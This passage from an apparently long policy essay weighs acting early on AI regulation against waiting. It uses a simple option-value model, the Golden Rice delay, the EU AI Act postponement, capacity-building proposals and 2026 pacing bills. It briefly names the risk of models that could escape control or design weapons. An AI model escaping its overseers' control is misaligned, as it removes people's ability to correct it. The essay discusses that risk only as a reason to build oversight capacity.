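An approximate figure could still settle some decisions. In the earlier example with a loss of 100 and a policy that costs 5, the society should wait if s is above 53 percent. If the information is ten years away, that means the risk of losing the capacity to act must be below about 6 percent a year. Small errors matter near that threshold. An 80 percent chance of success at each of the three steps was just too low to justify waiting, but 90 percent at each would give a 73 percent chance of acting in time, which is high enough. Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities to within ten percentage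 points, so for a threat and a policy of this size, the evidence from 2026 favors neither acting now nor waiting.

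## What does acting too early cost?

In comparing acting now with waiting, we have so far assumed that a policy adopted today would cost 5 and, if the threat were real, prevent the whole loss of 100. These assumptions favor early action, because a government that acts before it understands a threat may pay more than it expected and prevent less.

### Where the costs come from

The most direct harm from acting too early is that people go without a technology's benefits while a rule holds it back. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument against state and local AI laws in the United States, where lawmakers proposed hundreds of them in two years. In the running example, raising the policy's cost from 5 to 6 lowers the critical surviving capacity from 53 percent to 43 percent, so the society needs a stronger reason to doubt that it can act later to justify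 acting early.

Early rules can be a poor fit for later AI systems. Many of the tools governments use to regulate AI date from a time when each system did one task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the assumptions behind these tools fail for general-purpose AI, although policymakers still try to cover both single-task and general-purpose systems with one regulatory target.

Other rules were sensible when lawmakers wrote them but fit badly with what came later. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave an example in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Freedom of information laws let the public request government records, and Ball says that under these laws officials' questions to a chatbot are less private than an ordinary conversation. Young officials get around this by using AI on their personal accounts, so laws meant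 to make government more open have helped to hide how officials use AI.

A restriction can also stop people from finding out that it was unnecessary, which is why Gans's model of learning by use favoured fast adoption. A second Gans paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), finds that rules applied after the fact, particularly liability for harm, work better than advance restrictions in most scenarios. The best choice depends on how large the harm could be compared with the technology's benefits. Liability lets people keep using the technology and learning about it, but it requires a court that can still make the company pay.

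If a company responds to a strict rule by moving abroad, the country loses the jobs and may still face the risk, since harm from AI can cross borders. This possibility is a weaker argument for waiting than it seems, because the company could also leave if the rule came ten years later.

Finally, a government that raises a false alarm may find it harder to act on the next threat. Suppose a second threat, as likely and as serious as the first, comes later, and a false alarm about the first cuts the chance of acting on the second by ten percentage points. This would add 0.86 on average to the cost of early action, bringing it to 5.86. Waiting costs 5.25 if the society has an even chance of keeping its capacity to act, so waiting would then be better. If that chance is only 20 percent, waiting costs 8.10, and the society should still act now.

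### How well an early rule has to work

Delayed benefits and outdated rules raise the policy's cost, C. A poorly aimed rule, or one that companies can escape by moving, prevents less of the loss. Let e be the share of the loss, L, that early action prevents. If the threat has probability p, acting now costs on average

C + p(1 − e)L.

The cost of waiting stays the same, on the assumption that a society that has learned what the threat is will choose a policy that works. Acting now is better if

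e > C/(pL) + s(L − C)/L,

where s is surviving capacity, as before. The first term is the share that early action would have to prevent if there were no second chance, which is 50 percent in the example. The second term is what the society gives up by not waiting, and it grows with s.

At s = 0.5, early action has to prevent more than 97.5 percent of the loss, and few first attempts at regulation work that well. At s = 0.2, 69 percent is enough.

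These figures assume that nobody can change the early rule. But if the society keeps its capacity to act, it can usually improve a rule that turns out to be badly designed. It may also be able to repeal the rule after a false alarm and avoid part of its cost. The next table shows how much of the loss early action has to prevent under each assumption.

| Surviving capacity, s | Rule cannot change | Society can improve the rule later at no cost | Society can repeal the rule after a false alarm and save half its cost |
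|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.5 percent | 95 percent | 75 percent |
| 0.4 | 88 percent | 80 percent | 66 percent |
| 0.2 | 69 percent | 61 percent | 47 percent |
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent | 28 percent |

Both changes strengthen the case for acting early, but repeal helps more because it is useful after a false alarm, which has a probability of 90 percent. An improvement is useful only if the threat is real and the society's capacity survives. If the society can both repeal and improve its early action, then at s = 0.5 that action has to prevent only half of the loss.

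The cost of improving the rule also has to be low. If it is 5, the same as for a new policy, the threshold at s = 0.5 stays at 97.5 percent. A literature review by New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation concludes that static rules written in advance are ineffective for AI and recommends adaptive ones, such as supervised trials and staged deployment. The second column of the table corresponds to a static rule.

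### The cost of delaying Golden Rice

The best-known estimate of the harm precaution can do concerns Golden Rice. Scientists developed a prototype in 1999 by adding two genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. More than a decade after the prototype was developed, no country had approved the rice.

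Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, used a real-options model to examine what could explain the delay in India. In the model, the government can approve the rice today or wait to learn whether its fears about the crop are justified. Learning this takes ten years on average, and there is an even chance that the fears are unfounded. The rice would bring net benefits of $2.76 billion, with each healthy year of life valued at only $500.

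If the government waits, it has a 50% chance of collecting those benefits, about ten years late, so waiting is worth $1.07 billion. Waiting is better only if approving the rice today would cause harm that the government values at more than the difference, about $1.70 billion, which is about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power over the government. They also calculate that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of the ten-year delay.

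The model subtracts the full $1.70 billion of feared harm from the value of immediate approval, even though it also assumes a 50% chance that the fears are wrong. The figure makes more sense as an average of the two outcomes. In that case, the harm would have to be about $3.4 billion if it happened, which is more than the rice is worth. A harm smaller than the rice's value would not stop a government from approving the rice, even after the harm was confirmed.

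Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002, when the calculation starts. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected it by then, and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Because each genetic modification needed separate approval, developers worked on one version at a time instead of testing several in parallel. If the rice could not have been ready before 2007, however, the same method gives a loss of about 660,000 healthy years by 2012, less than half the published figure.

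The other main objection was that supplements, fortified food and better diets could solve vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman agreed that Golden Rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives existed everywhere, but pointed out that the deficiency remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. They cited estimates that the rice would save a year of healthy life in India for $3 to $19, much less than the alternatives.

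The model also cannot show why the government delayed. Its estimate of the size of the fears is based on the delay, so it cannot distinguish slow administration from powerful opponents. The estimate of lost life does not depend on that inference, and it shows that precaution can do irreversible harm. About three-quarters of the health benefits came from preventing deaths and permanent damage to children's eyes. *The loss from underutilizing GM technologies*, which uses a related method, finds that Golden Rice would have to do between $2.7 billion and $29 billion of damage to justify the delay.

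The sooner a government expects to learn whether a feared cost is real, the smaller that cost needs to be to justify waiting. In the rice case, a feared cost of $1.46 billion would be enough to justify delay if the answer were two years away on average, compared with $1.70 billion if it were ten years away. Opponents can therefore gain by raising a new concern just before each decision, and the government may wait repeatedly for an answer that always seems near. This result applies well beyond rice. Opponents of an AI law, for example, could use the same tactic to postpone it.

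### The European Union postpones its own rules

The European Union's AI Act is an example of lawmakers setting duties before anyone had worked out how to meet them. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The strictest cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. Companies were due to start following most of these rules on August 2, 2026.

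They did not have to, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. The next table combines its dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
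| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

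The new dates were still in place in late November 2026, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was asking for comments on a form that some users of high-risk systems will need from December 2027.

The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked for the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Parliament and Council concluded that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. When it announced the agreement, the Commission also presented the changes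 as a way to make Europe more competitive.

A company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money earlier than it had to, and may need to change its systems again when the remaining standards appear. Next time, it may wait to see whether the deadline holds before preparing. Nobody has published a reliable total for the costs of acting early.

The case also supports the assumption that governments can revise early rules. The EU changed its law before the most costly duties began, and tightened it in one respect by adding a ban. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only bought itself time. The revision mostly reflects what lawmakers learned about their own readiness. It is little evidence of whether the high-risk rules would prevent harm, because companies have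 not yet had to follow them.

An earlier change to the Act makes a better case for waiting. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, and lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. If the EU had passed the original text, the Act would have had no chapter on the systems that now cause most concern. Those later rules did take effect on time and are producing information. Uuk reports that the Commission has used the Act to question OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards.

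### Locking in the wrong order

Ball's main worry about early regulation is that a wrong first choice could leave society stuck with a poor political and economic order, which is a larger concern than compliance costs. He does not doubt that AI will matter, since he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. But he argues that "regulation invites path dependency": once a government has chosen a problem, written rules for it and built an agency, later policy tends to follow the same path.

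Ball thinks this could happen in several ways. A government might concentrate on AI systems that escape control when the greater danger is that a few companies become too powerful. It might regulate models by the computing power used to train them, a measure he expects to age badly, when it should regulate the companies. AI companies might also capture the new agency. His most detailed example is open-source AI, which anyone can run and modify. Ball thinks it could spread power more widely, and that rules written for large companies might make it too hard to produce. He admits open-source AI might turn out to be a terrible idea, but says it is too early to know.

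Such a rule can make the loss larger, which the model represents as a negative e. Suppose an early law has a 70 percent chance of preventing 90 percent of the loss and a 30 percent chance of making the loss 20 percent worse. On average, it prevents 57 percent of the loss. If nobody can change the law later, the society should adopt it only if its surviving capacity is below about 7 percent.

The strongest reply is that the absence of rules also creates lock-in. Callander, for example, warns that industries can grow strong enough to block regulation. The EU's postponement creates a legal form of this problem. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring hiring and credit systems under this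 exemption. Companies that update their software often may lose the exemption fairly quickly, but it rewards companies for leaving old designs unchanged.

Ball's fears strengthen this reply. He says that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". Such a company could emerge under weak rules as well as bad ones, and a legislature would probably find it harder to control than today's companies. This worry is a reason to expect a low s, which makes waiting worse. Anyone who also accepts Ball's argument about bad rules, which is a reason to expect a low e, has to judge which danger is greater.

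A legislature can repeal a bad law if it can find the votes, although an agency and the companies that benefit from the law may resist. To break up a dominant company, it needs the votes and also has to enforce its decision against that company. This suggests that the absence of rules may be the harder mistake to undo when it lets private power grow. But a bad law could be harder to undo if it creates a dominant company, for instance by imposing costs that only the largest developers can afford.

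Judging by his record, Ball seems to object to large steps more than to early ones. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, but a year later he supported its successor, SB 53, because new "reasoning models" had impressed him. Waiting a year had given him useful evidence, and California could still pass a law. He also accepts taking small steps now, and favours measures that would be useful whichever danger turns out to be real.

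### Break-even analysis

A regulator usually knows more about what a rule will cost than about how much harm it will prevent. In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for AI rules because both costs and benefits are very uncertain and the possible harm may be close to existential. They propose break-even analysis as one alternative.

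With this method, the analyst calculates how much a rule would have to reduce a risk to be worth its cost, rather than estimating how much it will, and then asks whether that reduction is believable. The required reduction in probability is the cost of the rule divided by the size of the loss. A rule that costs 5 and might prevent a loss of 100 has to lower the probability of that loss by at least five percentage points. If the probability is 10 percent to begin with, the rule has to cut it at least in half.

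This is the 50 percent in the bottom row of the earlier table, where the society has no second chance. A simple break-even test compares the rule with doing nothing and leaves out the possibility of acting later with better information. If surviving capacity is 20 percent, the policy has to cut the risk by 6.9 points instead of five. If surviving capacity is 50 percent, it has to cut the risk by 9.75 points, which is almost the entire risk. A regulator who can wait should therefore use the stricter figure.

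The method works best when the possible loss is large but not enormous. Suppose a reporting rule costs companies $1 billion a year, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Experts could reasonably debate whether it would do so, for example by asking how many past accidents an early report would have prevented.

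If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the rule needs to lower its probability by only one in 100,000. Almost any rule might do that, and no evidence could show whether a particular one does. The rule might also cancel that benefit by raising the risk just as much, for instance by locking in the kind of order that Ball fears, and no one could show that it doesn't.

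## Which actions now keep later choices open?

Besides acting fully now or waiting, a society can take a capacity-preserving measure, which uses resources now so that the society can act later. For example, a rule that makes AI companies report safety problems mainly helps a government decide and act later, though it does not prevent a disaster by itself.

### What the ability to act later is worth

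In the running example, a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100, which a policy costing 5 would prevent. Suppose the society can spend 1 on inspectors, legal powers and secure ways to share information, and that this raises its surviving capacity, s, from 0.5 to 0.9. The average cost of waiting is then

0.1 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) = 1.45.

| Choice | Average cost |
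|---|---|
| Act now | 5.00 |
| Wait with s = 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Spend 1 to raise s to 0.9, then wait | 2.45 |

Raising surviving capacity from s to s′ reduces the average cost of waiting by

p(L − C)(s′ − s),

which is 0.1 × 95 × 0.4 = 3.8 here. A society that would otherwise just wait should pay up to that amount. If it could also act now, the measure has to beat a cost of 5 as well, so the most it should pay is 5 − 1.45 = 3.55. The 3.8 equals the increase in the two option values of postponing the policy. The quasi-option value rises from 2.25 to 4.05 and the simple option value from 2.5 to 4.5.

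Building capacity can be worthwhile even for people who think the threat is unlikely. If the threat has a 2 percent probability, the policy costs more than the average loss it would prevent, so the society should not adopt it now. Building enough capacity to raise s from 0.5 to 0.9 is still worth 0.76. People who disagree about restricting AI can therefore agree on building capacity, although the sceptics should be willing to spend less on it.

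The money also has to go to the step most likely to fail. Suppose the society has an 80 percent chance of completing each step: noticing the threat, agreeing on a response and carrying it out. A reporting rule that made noticing certain would lower the cost of waiting by about 1.2. If the chance of agreement were only 20 percent, the same rule would lower that cost by 0.3, and the society should act now with or without the rule.

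### Why waiting alone is not preparation

In the two-period model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company's own ability to use AI improves if it runs a trial before deciding whether to deploy, but does not change if it only waits.

Suppose deployment costs 10, and AI next year will bring the company either 8 or 14, with equal odds. A company that waits will deploy only in the good case, so waiting is worth 2 on average. If the company learned enough from a trial to get 50 percent more from AI, it would deploy in both cases, for a gain of 2 or 11 and an average of 6.5. The trial is therefore worth up to 4.5. If the company learned nothing from it, the trial would have no value, however uncertain the future was.

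Gaurav Tewari, who developed the model, works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners and has tested the model only on invented numbers. Its main result follows from the assumption that trials teach things waiting does not. This assumption is plausible for governments, because an agency that has never tested an advanced model will probably be slow and clumsy the first time. Tewari's model may overstate the value of waiting, since it assumes the company's existing ability never declines. It also leaves out the cost of staying ready, which Tewari notes could make giving up the option the better choice.

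### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, applies this third choice to AI governance. Its strategy is to build capacity quickly and avoid overregulation for now.

The essay rests on four assumptions:

- Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may well arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
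- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

A preview version of *Radical Optionality* listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published list leaves it out, and the case for capacity does not depend on it. The last assumption on the published list matters much more. If the society in the example could buy the same capacity after learning that the threat was real, it would pay only 10 percent of the time. The average cost would be 1.55 instead of 2.45, and there would be no reason to start early.

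Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would help a government notice a danger. Companies would publish some safety information and report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency. Employees who warned the government of a serious danger would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. California's current AI safety law gives its special protection only to staff who work on catastrophic risks.

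Other measures concern the ability to respond. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more AI experts than they need today, and suggest a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. They also want more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US agency that tests advanced models. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) notes that the UK's equivalent receives ten times as much funding. Finally, Congress should not block state AI laws before deciding what would replace them, because a federal ban on state rules would be hard to reverse.

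### Is the burden really negligible?

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the rule but did not object to the basic idea.

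That estimate covers sending the report, but not running the safety tests it describes or protecting the results from theft. The extra work may still be small for large developers that already run such tests. Audits take more staff time, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge, and compulsory testing could delay a product. The claim is therefore convincing for reporting and whistleblower protection, but less so for testing. It would not cover a power to block releases, which investors would have to consider even if the government never used it.

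Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open, because so much is at stake. The running example does not support this. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting costs 50.25 when s is 0.5 and 10.45 when it is 0.9, so the extra capacity saves almost 40 compared with waiting without it. But acting now still costs only 5, so very high stakes are a reason to act now unless early action is likely to fail.

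Winter and Bullock expect early action to fail often, and they cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete. If early action would prevent only 80 percent of the loss of 1,000, it would cost 25 on average, and the society should pay up to 14.55 to raise s to 0.9. The case for heavy spending on capacity therefore depends on both the size of the danger and early rules working badly.

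These measures would help a government discover that a new model could design weapons or escape control, but they would reveal much less about whether schools, companies and ministries were losing the ability to work without AI. To guard against gradual disempowerment, a government could write AI contracts that it can end without losing its records. It could also require its agencies to keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI, though this would cost more than the measures above.

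### Misuse, decay and capture

Building capacity can also make things worse. A libertarian might object that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and Bullock admits he "can't promise" that nobody will abuse them. But using a power too early is a very different risk from using it for the wrong purpose.

Premature use is the smaller risk. Suppose that once the government has the new capacity, it is tempted to adopt the policy even when there is no threat. Each such mistake wastes 5, and there is no threat 90 percent of the time. Building capacity is still better than acting now unless the chance of this mistake is above about 57 percent. Even if the mistake were certain, the society would do only somewhat worse than if it had adopted the policy at the start.

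Abuse has no such limit. A government might use its powers to punish a company that supports its opponents, or to take control of AI for itself. In the example, a 5 percent chance of an abuse that did damage of 51 would cancel the advantage over acting now. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War misused emergency authorities to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. Omitting them makes abuse less likely, but might also leave a well-informed government unable to act quickly.

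Capacity can also fade if nobody maintains it. If the society loses a tenth of its gain in s every year for ten years, s falls to 0.64 instead of staying at 0.9, and the total cost is 4.93, barely better than acting now. Spending another 1 in today's money to maintain the capacity would lower the total to 3.45. The administration dropped the proposed federal reporting rule less than ten years after it was proposed, once President Trump had revoked the order behind it.

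The industry might also capture the agency that oversees it. Suppose the society spends 1 and believes that s has risen to 0.9, but the agency has become too close to the companies and s is still 0.5. The society will then wait, at a total cost of 6.25, instead of acting now at a cost of 5. The spending is worthwhile only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that s has really risen to 0.9. The cost of building capacity therefore includes trial runs and outside reviews of the agency.

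### Triggers and later discretion

A government must decide when to use its capacity, however much it has. Lawmakers can leave that decision to their successors or agree on a trigger in advance. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, a law might require outside approval for any model that can carry out a major cyberattack by itself.

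A trigger makes its own mistakes. Suppose one leads to effective action in 90 percent of the cases where the threat is real, but also goes off in 20 percent of the cases where it is not. The average cost is

0.1 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 2.35.

Waiting to decide is better only if the society has more than about an 81 percent chance of acting in time. The comparison assumes that later decision-makers will know whether the threat is real, which favours waiting.

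A trigger is politically useful because lawmakers settle the argument before the industry has grown. In the United States, the difficulty of passing laws then helps protect their decision. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If a trigger were already law, its opponents would have to pass a bill to stop the restriction, instead of supporters having to pass one during a crisis.

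Triggers can also become obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. If the trigger in the example became outdated and caught only half of real threats, its average cost would rise to 6.15, which is worse than acting now. If officials could still act on their own when the trigger failed, with an even chance of success, the average cost would fall to 3.78.

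Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions because it can do so faster than a legislature. But an agency that can revise a threshold can also raise it under pressure from companies, which weakens the protection. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the agency lower the threshold by itself but requiring a vote to raise it, though this would make false alarms harder to correct.

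What happens when officials do nothing matters as much as the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would make CAISI test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. If the law instead required approval, with no deadline for the agency, a shortage of staff would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

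Gradual disempowerment is harder to tie to a trigger, because it can happen without any single model crossing a threshold. The trigger could instead be losing the ability to reverse course. For example, if a ministry failed a planned trial of running a benefits office without AI for a week, the law could stop it from automating more of its work until it passed.

### From an option to a slower pace

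In 2026 the debate moved quickly from preparing to slow AI development towards slowing it. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed. The signatories argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

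The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the request was to prepare for later coordination, not to change the pace immediately. It was therefore purely a request for capacity. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AI above a certain capability level. A government could do this only if it could measure capability reliably and find out who was building what.

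By September, Anthropic's chief executive was going beyond asking for an option and arguing that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Three of them, on risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies, mainly build the capacity to act. The other two are restrictions: a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control over the general pace of development. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

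Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the proposed legal speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither step needed a new law, but a company can drop a voluntary limit when a rival gets ahead.

A required wait can also preserve the capacity to act. The regulator in an earlier example needed 12 months to write rules, while major changes in AI came every 10 months, so its rules were always out of date. If a 90-day wait stretched the gap between changes to 13 months, the rules would be current for one month in each cycle. With a 14-day wait, they would still always be out of date. The gain would be smaller if companies used the wait to prepare other improvements.

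*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that Congress is considering. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so states would keep their own ability to act. In the next table, "capacity" means a power that the government may leave unused, and "restriction" means a duty that applies from the start.

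| Proposal | Capacity | Restriction | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | Tools for slowing development later | None | No date |
| Amodei's plan, November | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies | Wait of 60 to 90 days, slower general pace | After Congress passes a law, though Anthropic has begun voluntary steps |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator, independent testing, power to block models | No binding federal safety standards | After it passes |
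| MONITOR Act | New regulator, independent testing | Approval required before any advanced model's release | After it passes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, powers to block models and limit the growth of capabilities | Safety standards, liability for harm to third parties | Emergency halt orders almost at once after it passes, most other measures 18 months later |

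The FRONTIER Act comes closest to radical optionality. The MONITOR Act uses the option immediately by making every advanced model wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act does some of both, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

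Hashim and colleagues see the 18-month delay as the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most of it would not apply until December 2028. If AI kept improving at twice its earlier speed, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. The delay has some use, since the government would need time to hire and train its evaluators. But it means that the government would have the power to halt a model long before it had people who could tell when to use that power. Congress could fund the evaluators first, in a separate and less controversial bill.

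Even an early start date depends on a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The executive branch can move faster. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But a later administration could drop that demand as easily as the Trump administration dropped the Biden reporting rule.

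A weak law could also use up the chance to pass a better one. Anthropic had circulated a draft bill to lawmakers before it leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and could forestall stronger rules. A modest law preserves later choices only if it leaves existing powers in place and makes the next law easier to pass, for instance by producing evidence that Congress must consider by a fixed date.
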